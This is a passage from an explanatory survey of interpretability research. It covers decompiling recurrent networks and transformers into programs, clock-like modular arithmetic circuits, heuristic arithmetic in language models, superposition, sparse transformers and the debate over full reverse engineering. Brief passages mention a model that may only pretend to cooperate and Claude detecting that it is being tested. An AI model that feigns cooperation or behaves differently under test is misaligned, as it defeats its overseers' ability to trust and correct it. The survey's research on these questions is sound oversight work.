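3. Match each hidden state to a set of whole numbers or bits.
4. Record the network as a state machine, using tables that give the next state for each state and input, and the output for each state.
5. Use symbolic regression to find a short formula for each table, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

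The second step changes the coordinates that describe the hidden state, much as turning the grid on a map changes a point's coordinates without moving the point. MIPS chooses coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect each other as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This can make the resulting program much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, MIPS without this step produced a program whose variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, with further constants such as 472 and 480 in its formulas. With the step, the program computes the same sums by storing the last five numbers and adding them.

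In the third step, MIPS looks for a regular grid among the hidden states. Suppose a single hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, and the program can store the whole numbers instead. The network that adds binary numbers has hidden states in four tight clusters, which MIPS interprets as the four combinations of two bits. The formulas it found for them are:

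new output = carry XOR x XOR y

new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

Here x and y are the next digits of the two numbers. If both are 1 and there is no carry, the output is 0 and the new carry is 1. This is the usual column-by-column addition, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was a leading language model in January 2024 but is now outdated, solved 30 of the 62 from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had removed every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate applies only to extraction from networks that already give the right answers. Fourteen of the 32 successes were closely related tasks that involve adding up numbers or repeating an earlier input.

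In some failures, the hidden states nearly formed a grid, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the tables. A person might still guess the formula, but the search rejects any formula that doesn't fit exactly. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. In other failures, the network did not use discrete states. Networks that had to report the most frequent number so far stored continuous quantities, and MIPS has no variables for these. Success could also depend on small changes to the task. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. Michaud and colleagues say many of the failures were narrow.

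### A programming language for transformers

Transformers have no single state that they update symbol by symbol, because attention can fetch information from any earlier position. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP in 2021 to describe this kind of computation. A RASP program selects which positions supply information to which others and aggregates that information, as attention heads do. It also applies functions to each position separately, as feed-forward networks do.

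The compiler Tracr turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the reverse, decompiling a transformer into a RASP program. The method applies to transformers with a standard design and standard training, unlike the methods that train Transformer Programs or the Discrete Transformer. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it is the first such method.

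Their target language is a dialect called D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Each ordinary variable holds a list of numbers for every position in the sequence. Two variables exist from the start. The variable *token* has one entry for each symbol in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 everywhere else, and *pos* records the position in the same way. A program creates the rest with four operations:

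- *Select* gives a score to each pair of positions, α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q(i) is a variable at the current position i, k(s) is a variable at position s, and A is a matrix. It can also score s alone.
- *Aggregate* adds up the scores from one or more selects, turns them into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of a variable over all positions up to the current one.
- An *element-wise operation* applies a function to the variables at each position.
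- *Project* multiplies a variable by a matrix to give every possible next token a score.

If both variables in a select are *token*, the score is the entry of A in the row for the current token and the column for the earlier one. A reader can look up, for example, the score for a current 7 and an earlier 9. D-RASP differs from other dialects of RASP mainly in using softmax, which lets it reproduce a transformer's attention exactly.

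### The exact rewriting

At the start, a transformer adds a learned list of numbers for the token at each position to another for the position itself. With these lists as the columns of two matrices E and P, the sum at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i). An attention head then scores each earlier position s with two more matrices, Q and K:

(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(s) + P·pos(s))

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term is one select operation. The matrix for the first term is EᵀQᵀKE, which has a row and a column for each token. Multiplying these matrices sums over the transformer's hidden dimensions, which have no obvious meaning, so they don't appear in the result.

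The program's length therefore doesn't depend on how many hidden numbers the transformer has. Translations into logic, such as Merrill and Sabharwal's into majority logic, usually need a separate formula for each hidden number. Huang and colleagues obtained essentially the same program from a model that found the more common of two bits using 16 hidden numbers per position and from one that found the most common of 26 letters using 256.

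The head's output is also the sum of a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions, and the program keeps these two averages as new variables. The next layer treats them like the original two, and so on up to the final scores. Feed-forward networks are harder to split this way, so the first version of the program contains each of them as an unexplained function.

Layer normalization threatens this separation. Before each component, it subtracts the mean from the list of numbers at a position and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the contributions together, so the contribution of one variable is no longer independent of the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the division:

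(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

The values γ and β come from training, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ′ is the new fixed multiplier. If this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program provably has the same outputs as the transformer. The assumption is plausible, since earlier experiments showed that language models can work almost as well with a fixed multiplier after some extra training. But it is only approximately true of real models and false for some. Huang and colleagues therefore train the multipliers for each model, without retraining the model itself, and check whether its answers stay the same.

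### From 16 million lines to three

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The initial program decompiled from a one-layer model had 56 lines, and the one from a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Both models had four attention heads per layer.

The number of lines grows rapidly because every layer multiplies the number of variables. Each of the four heads adds a new version of every existing variable, which turns 2 variables into 10. Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward network into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number to 20. Each further layer multiplies it by ten. Selects compare pairs of variables, so the number of selects grows a hundredfold per layer.

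| Part of the four-layer model | Variables at its start | Lines of program |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |

In the last layer, 2,000 variables form 4 million ordered pairs. One select per pair for each of the four heads makes 16 million lines.

Most of these lines turn out to be unnecessary, and causal pruning finds the ones that matter. It replaces the information that flows through a connection with a constant that is the same for every input. If the model's answers hardly change, the program does not need that connection. Testing the connections one at a time would be slow, so Huang and colleagues give each of them an adjustable gate and train all the gates at once to minimise

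difference from the original outputs + λ × expected number of connections

A gate can be partly open during training but must end up fully open or fully shut, much like the relaxed choices in a logic gate network. A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually matches the model less well. Huang and colleagues try many values of λ and choose the shortest program with a fidelity of at least 90%. They count an input as a match only if the program and the model agree on every token of the answer.

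They avoid writing out 16 million lines by pruning in stages. They first prune connections between whole heads and feed-forward networks, then expand only the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual selects.

Their smallest worked example is a model with one layer and one head, whose initial program has 13 lines.

| Lines | What they calculate | After pruning |
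|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Scores that compare tokens and positions | Removed, so all positions get equal weight |
| 5 | Weighted average of the tokens so far | Kept |
| 6 | Weighted average of the positions so far | Removed |
| 7 | Output of the feed-forward network | Removed |
| 8–12 | Next-token scores from each of the five variables | Only the scores from line 5 kept |
| 13 | Sum of the scores, followed by softmax | Kept |

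The result is a three-line program, and the models that began with 56 and 16,201,616 lines shrink to equivalent programs. Bakalova (2026) explains in a blog post that the average of the tokens acts as a count of each letter, and the program uses these counts directly as scores. For the string "obro", the model reads a start marker, the four letters and a separator. Each of the six tokens has a weight of 1/6, so "o" scores 2/6 and "b" and "r" score 1/6 each. The program ignores the two markers and answers "o".

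### Naming the operations

Even a three-line program can be hard to read, because a line can contain a large matrix or an entire feed-forward network. Huang and colleagues therefore try to replace each of these with an operation from a small library. The library's matrices include one that selects earlier tokens equal to the current one, one that selects the position just before the current one, and one that selects every third position. Its functions include one that turns the largest entry in a list into 1 and all the others into 0. A replacement for a matrix must preserve at least 95% of the pruned program's fidelity. If nothing in the library fits, further training pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

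The program for copying a string without repeated symbols needed only library matrices. It is an induction head, which finds the current symbol earlier in the input and outputs the symbol that followed it. Theorists had predicted this mechanism for the task.

In the published programs, the library supplied such simple names for only 34% of selects, 30% of projects and 19% of feed-forward functions. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but its one select uses a learned matrix with more than 22,000 entries. A picture of the matrix still makes clear that each number gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than itself, so after writing 4, the model finds the next number up. A feed-forward function then picks the strongest candidate, or ends the list if no larger number remains. Huang and colleagues worked out what this function does by inspecting its outputs on sample inputs.

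The program for nested brackets determines which symbols may come next when brackets can nest at most four deep. Averaging gives the shares of opening and closing brackets but not their number, and a share alone does not determine the depth. The start marker occurs exactly once, so the program uses its share as the unit. For example, after the start marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by 0.4, which is twice the share of the start marker, so the current depth is two. The program allows another opening bracket if this difference is less than four times the share of the start marker. It allows a closing bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets, and the end of the string if the two shares are equal.

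Models that perform equally well can contain different programs. One model learned to copy strings in which single symbols could repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols could not. It compared the current and previous symbols separately and added the two scores. After further training, it used its feed-forward network to combine three symbols into a single variable. Its program was then harder to read, although it copied no better.

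### Which models have readable programs

Huang and colleagues studied length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. They trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Theorists had conjectured that transformers achieve length generalization on tasks that have a short RASP program. Such a program applies the same operations at every length, whereas a collection of tricks for short inputs may fail on long ones.

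For each task, they trained models with many different settings and kept the one that generalized best. They counted a model as generalizing if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right.

| Type of task | Did the best model generalize to longer inputs? | Tasks | Tasks with a successful decompilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
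| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks were finding the most frequent letter, two versions of finding the more common bit, counting from one number to another, sorting, and three kinds of copying. The three failures were copying with unrestricted repeats, parity and binary addition. The transformer had never properly learned binary addition, and got only half of the sums right even at the training lengths. Binary addition can be extracted from a network, since MIPS had done so from a recurrent one.

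The contrast also appears between models trained on the same task, copying strings without repeated symbols. The method decompiled a two-layer model that was right on 99.1% of the longest inputs. It failed on a four-layer model that was perfect at the training lengths but got none of the longest inputs right. A model can also become decompilable late in training. At step 1,400, the method could not yet decompile the two-layer model, which copied 99.9% of short strings correctly but only 81.0% of the longest ones.

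The link is strong but not exact across new models trained from different random starts, ten for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks.

| Task | Models that generalized | Models decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
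| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Extraction produced programs from two models for the interleaved strings, even though those models did not generalize. It produced no program from at least three models that did generalize, all of which copied strings with no repeated pairs.

Part of the link could come from how Huang and colleagues measure fidelity. Their programs have to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including any erratic answers it gives to long ones, so a model could use a simple method for short inputs and still fail. To check this, they took six models that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor at greater lengths, and required a match only at the training lengths. Three became decompilable. For the other three, fidelity was still close to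 zero once a fixed multiplier replaced the division in layer normalization. The measurement therefore explains some of the failures, but some models do reach correct answers in a complicated way.

The email network of Weiss and colleagues fits the same pattern, although it was recurrent and they used a different method. It too had perfect test results but generalized badly and yielded no small automaton. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable networks, because the networks that work reliably on new lengths are also the ones people most want to use.

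### How much a 90% match shows

A program that agrees with a model on 90% of random inputs probably captures its main method, especially when the answer is a long list and every item has to match. But it may be wrong on one input in ten, and the fidelity figure does not identify those inputs. Whether a decompilation counts as successful also depends on when fidelity is measured. Huang and colleagues judge success before they name the operations. Naming lowered fidelity to 80% and 86% for two of the models, although other models for the same tasks yielded programs with fidelity above 90%. Average fidelity after naming was 95% across all the decompiled models.

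The models had at most four layers and 256 hidden numbers per position, and some tasks were very easy. Three of the nine decompiled languages need no attention. For strings made only of 1s, the program always gives the same answer, because another 1 or the end of the string may follow at any point. The programs for the other two only look up which symbols may follow the current one. The harder cases, such as sorting and nested brackets, are better evidence that training can produce a short algorithm.

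### Whether a failure means there is no short program

Huang and colleagues argue that the method's failures on models that generalize poorly reveal something about those models rather than a weakness in the method. They think such models probably rely on heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They acknowledge that the method could also miss a program that exists, for instance if layer normalization is essential to the model's computation, but consider this uncommon.

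It may be more common than they suggest, judging from the results on formal languages. The method decompiled the models for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed on the one for depth 3, even though that model was right on every test at every length. A short program for depth 3 certainly exists, since changing the 4 in the depth-4 program to a 3 produces one. The model may have learned something messier, or it may have learned a similar method that uses the division in layer normalization, which the rewriting replaces with a constant. The failures on the five languages whose models generalized all involved layer normalization.

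Another of the five languages, in which a string of 0s, 1s and 2s must contain a 0 followed only by 2s, supports Huang and colleagues' view. C-RASP, a dialect based on counting, provably cannot express this language, so one would expect a search for a short program of that kind to fail. Huang and colleagues also pruned the failed models with their original layer normalization. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% fidelity, so layer normalization was not the only obstacle.

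Even if a network stays dense after pruning, a short program for it may still exist. Gradient descent on the gates can miss the smallest sufficient set of connections, and the results of Adolfi and colleagues suggest that no fast method can always find it. A successful decompilation is much easier to assess, since anyone can run the program and compare its answers with the model's. Researchers could estimate how often the method misses a program by applying it to transformers known to contain one, such as those Tracr builds. These are an imperfect substitute for trained models, which may carry out the same program less tidily.

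Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a short RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data is so varied. They think language models may still contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models, carry out essentially the same steps as the extracted copying program.

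## Learned algorithms that do not reduce to short rules

When decompilation fails, people may still be able to understand the network in other terms. Researchers have worked out parts of several networks in detail, and some of the procedures they found are hard to express as a short list of rules.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is a transformer that adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

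By then the network had placed the numbers on circles. If one step around a circle is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.186, then 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 20 at 63.7. The two angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is a full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7. This method works without checking whether the sum exceeds 112, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

The network uses five circles with different step sizes. Circle k represents the number a by cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two numbers using a standard identity:

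cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

A similar identity gives the sine. Each possible answer c receives approximately the score

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where αₖ is the weight of circle k. Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A single circle would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. On circle 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

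The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell, so the part of the scores that the formula leaves out was not helping. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

This account is precise, but it is most naturally written in trigonometry. A simpler rule matches the network's answers almost perfectly: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. But this rule describes a different procedure, since the network never compares a sum with 113, and it cannot predict what happens when someone removes a circle. Boolean logic also suits the mechanism poorly. Turning each sine and cosine into true or false would discard most of the information about position that the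 next step needs, and an exact Boolean version would have to spell out every multiplication digit by digit.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which networks trained under different settings learned different mechanisms for the same task. For example, simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes that these networks share a more abstract algorithm.

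### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the components involved, they replaced one component's output with its output for a different calculation and measured how much the answer changed.

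When the language model Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of results from 140 to 165. The correct answer, 158, is the only number whose score all three raise.

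For each arithmetic operation, an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to some type of heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on calculations that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other calculations. The model still got many of the calculations that fit the pattern right because each answer draws on several heuristics.

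A heuristic of this kind is close to an if-then rule, so in a sense the network translates into rules. But there are thousands of them, many do not always fire when they should, and the answer depends on how much each one contributes. Llama3-8B's errors show why the size of the contributions matters. On average, more heuristics matched a calculation it got wrong than one it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

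Networks can also learn a much simpler way to add, such as the column-by-column method that MIPS recovered from a recurrent network. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method.

### Tracing paths through Claude

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024, also adds by combining partial results. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced the method they used. The researchers train a replacement model that uses "features", many of which stand for recognisable concepts, in place of the original's feed-forward neurons. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer.

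Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude with 30 million features. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while a parallel path works out its last digit exactly. The exact path uses features that act like entries in a lookup table. One of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

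Other graphs look more like logic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A first-order rule could express this: if city x is in state y, and z is the capital of y, answer z. But Claude also used a shortcut, so the rule describes only part of the computation.

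The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model copies its attention patterns from the original model, so the method does not explain them, and error terms that nobody can interpret correct any remaining differences. Each graph also applies to only one prompt, whereas a rule should cover many.

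### More features than neurons

Lindsey and colleagues use a replacement model because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair.

| Feature | Neurons it switches on |
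|---|---|
| Dog | 1 and 2 |
| Red | 1 and 3 |
| French | 1 and 4 |
| Past tense | 2 and 3 |
| Number | 2 and 4 |
| Question | 3 and 4 |

If only one feature is present at a time, the active pair identifies it. A later unit can detect "dog" by adding neurons 1 and 2 and checking whether the sum reaches 2. The scheme fails when features occur together, because "dog" and "question" switch on all four neurons, and so do "red" and "number". Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

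This prevents a translation that gives each neuron its own symbol. Neuron 1 means "dog or red or French", so a rule that uses it as a condition mixes three unrelated subjects. Real networks spread features over many more neurons, with unequal strengths.

### Rules for features and code for attention heads

To get around superposition, researchers can first extract features and then write rules about them. They often extract the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the hidden values as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads.

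The basic rule is a skip-gram, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", which makes "English" more likely after "speaks" if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text. An absence rule has the opposite effect, so a mention of Montreal can make "English" less likely. When both kinds of rule apply, the result may depend on which pattern occurs more often, which is in effect a counting rule.

About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe a majority of the features well. In the first layer, more than a quarter of features also involved absence rules, and skip-gram rules fitted later layers less well. The test was lenient, because the rules only had to distinguish a feature's strongest activations from texts in which it was completely inactive. The total length is also a problem. Friedman and colleagues sampled 14,400 features, 100 from each head, and at 100 rules per feature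 these alone would need 1.44 million rules.

Code can be much shorter when an attention head follows a general pattern, such as attending to the first word of every text. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write a Python function for each attention head in four other language models. Each function must predict from the text alone how much each word attends to the others.

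The fit is measured as an overlap: the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if a head divides its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two words and the program predicts 0.5 for each, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The average overlap for GPT-2 small is 69% in the paper's main text but 61% in an appendix. For 96% of the model's heads, the best program was written for a different head.

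Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention patterns in three of the models with programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

This result is less impressive for some heads. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, so these heads were probably contributing little. When more heads were replaced, the programs did less damage than deletion, as they did throughout the tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3B. The programs also explain only which tokens a head attends to, while the original weights still determine what information it takes from them.

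### Networks trained with few connections

Superposition is less of a problem if training discourages it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many others.

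For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its mechanism translates easily into a rule. An early layer calculates two numbers for the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the closing one.

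A circuit that determines how to close a list is harder to express in terms of true and false. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and uses a high enough average as a sign that one list is inside another. The average falls as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on very long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The rule "count the open brackets" would be easier to read but would not predict this error.

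Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and at a fixed size, making a model sparser worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

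One way around this problem is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one and translate changes in the first into changes in the second. In an early test, Gao and colleagues altered the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark. Translating that change to the ordinary model made it much more likely to choose a single mark where a double one was correct.

A circuit explains one task, but a weight in it may do something else in other texts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a readable role across all the text a model handles. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python conditions to describe those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one consists of letters".

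A condition passed if the positions where it held accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect and the remaining positions accounted for no more than 25%. It also had to hold at no more than half of all positions, because a condition that is nearly always true explains nothing.

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
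| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. A condition also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does.

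### No short program, or the wrong level?

Large networks may contain no short program, which could explain these mixed results. Gao and colleagues accept that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". This is plausible for irregular tasks such as naming the world's capital cities, where no formula can replace the list. Language models store a great many facts of this kind. The arithmetic heuristics show that a model may also use a long procedure for a task that has a short one.

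Another possibility is that researchers are studying networks at the wrong level. In support, some cite a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games. They recorded the activity of individual transistors and disabled them to see which games stopped working. They learned little about how the chip processes information, even though it was running programs. One transistor may help to keep score, draw a character and play a sound, because a program's variables and subroutines do not correspond to particular transistors. Neurons that respond to unrelated things may likewise be part of a program organised at another level.

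The experiment shows that the wrong tools can miss a program that exists, but it is not evidence that any particular neural network contains one. Engineers designed the 6502 to run programs, whereas nobody knows in advance whether training a network has produced one.

Better evidence comes from a network that looked messy until researchers analysed it differently. Transformers can learn to multiply on a clock as well as to add, but in earlier studies multiplication seemed to involve almost every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using an analysis suited to addition. Writing numbers as powers of the same base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. If numbers wrap around at 7, then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which equals 5. When researchers order the numbers by their exponents, they find that the network uses only a few frequencies, and its algorithm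 becomes readable.

Something similar could be true of part of the arithmetic in language models. A neuron that favours every answer ending in 8 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, like a position on a circle. Other researchers have found such wave-like features in language models given extra training on addition, though Nikankin and colleagues consider them only one part of a larger mechanism. Researchers studying modular arithmetic can also use its well-known mathematical structure as a guide, which they lack for most of what language models do.

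### The dispute over full reverse engineering

In late 2025, interpretability researchers disagreed publicly about whether complete understanding was still a sensible goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, and it urged more researchers to do the same. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on test tasks. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only if these fail.

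Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, leads the team. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested. Simply steering the model's hidden values had worked better there than more complex methods.

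In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, the first author of the sparse-transformer paper, defended the original goal of full understanding. Gao compares such understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. Seeing inside a model matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be cooperating or only pretending to. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks methods are more likely to keep working if researchers know why they work.

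Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the sparse models were built to be readable.

A reply to Gao's post argues that no one can fully understand AI systems because they absorb more of the world's detail than a person could hold in mind. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in it that might change the answer. Some parts of a network also compensate when researchers disable others, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Another reply raises the possibility that every small region of the data has a good explanation but the whole has none.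 ReLU networks, with their many linear regions, come close to this.

The two sides agree on much of the research. The first critic wants ambitious work to continue and objects mainly to presenting a probably impossible goal as achievable. But the choice of goal matters a great deal for translating networks into code. A partial explanation may be enough to find a bug, while Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with programs needs an explanation that leaves out nothing important. Current methods are far from providing one. According to Gao, they all score zero on the strictest available measures of interpretability.

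AI could change what is practical by doing much of the work. Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the core of the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls. Three of the test networks were small language models with about seven million visible weights, trained on Python code, English or Japanese in Latin letters. In all 15 attempts, Claude's answer included the attention head that measurements had identified as copying earlier text.

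Claude did much worse when asked about the training data. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although this was correct for only one of the three models. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognises or can construct, but otherwise gives an answer that seemed likely beforehand. Researchers had already described copying heads in detail, so finding them does not show that an AI can recover an unfamiliar algorithm.

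## Checking extracted rules and replacing networks with verified code

Someone has to check a description of a network, whether a person or an AI wrote it. How strict the check must be depends on whether the network stays in use. If it does, the description has to be true of the network. A program that replaces the network has to do the job well, but it doesn't have to work the same way.

### What 99% fidelity permits

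Suppose a set of rules has 99% fidelity to a network that assesses loan applications. Over a million applications, an auditor who relies on the rules will be wrong about the network's decision about 10,000 times. To expect fewer than one error, the auditor needs fidelity above 99.9999%. Confirming that takes about three million tests, and the rules and the network must agree on every one.

The average also doesn't show where the rules and the network disagree. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, rules that match the network for everyone else and never for the self-employed still have 99% fidelity. Extraction tends to produce this pattern because a rule for a rare case makes the list longer but hardly raises fidelity, so a method that favours short lists will drop it early. For example, Lal and Mithal's shortened list for nursery admissions matched the network in nearly all test cases but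 reproduced only about half of its errors. The rarity of such inputs also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can search for them deliberately.

If the lender replaces the network with the rules, a disagreement between the two does no harm in itself. The lender needs to know how often the rules are right, and can test them on past loans or, if someone can state exactly what a right answer is, try to prove them correct.

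### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used imperfect explanations of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy, without replacing the network. Their proofs assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values, so a gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee but does not make it false.

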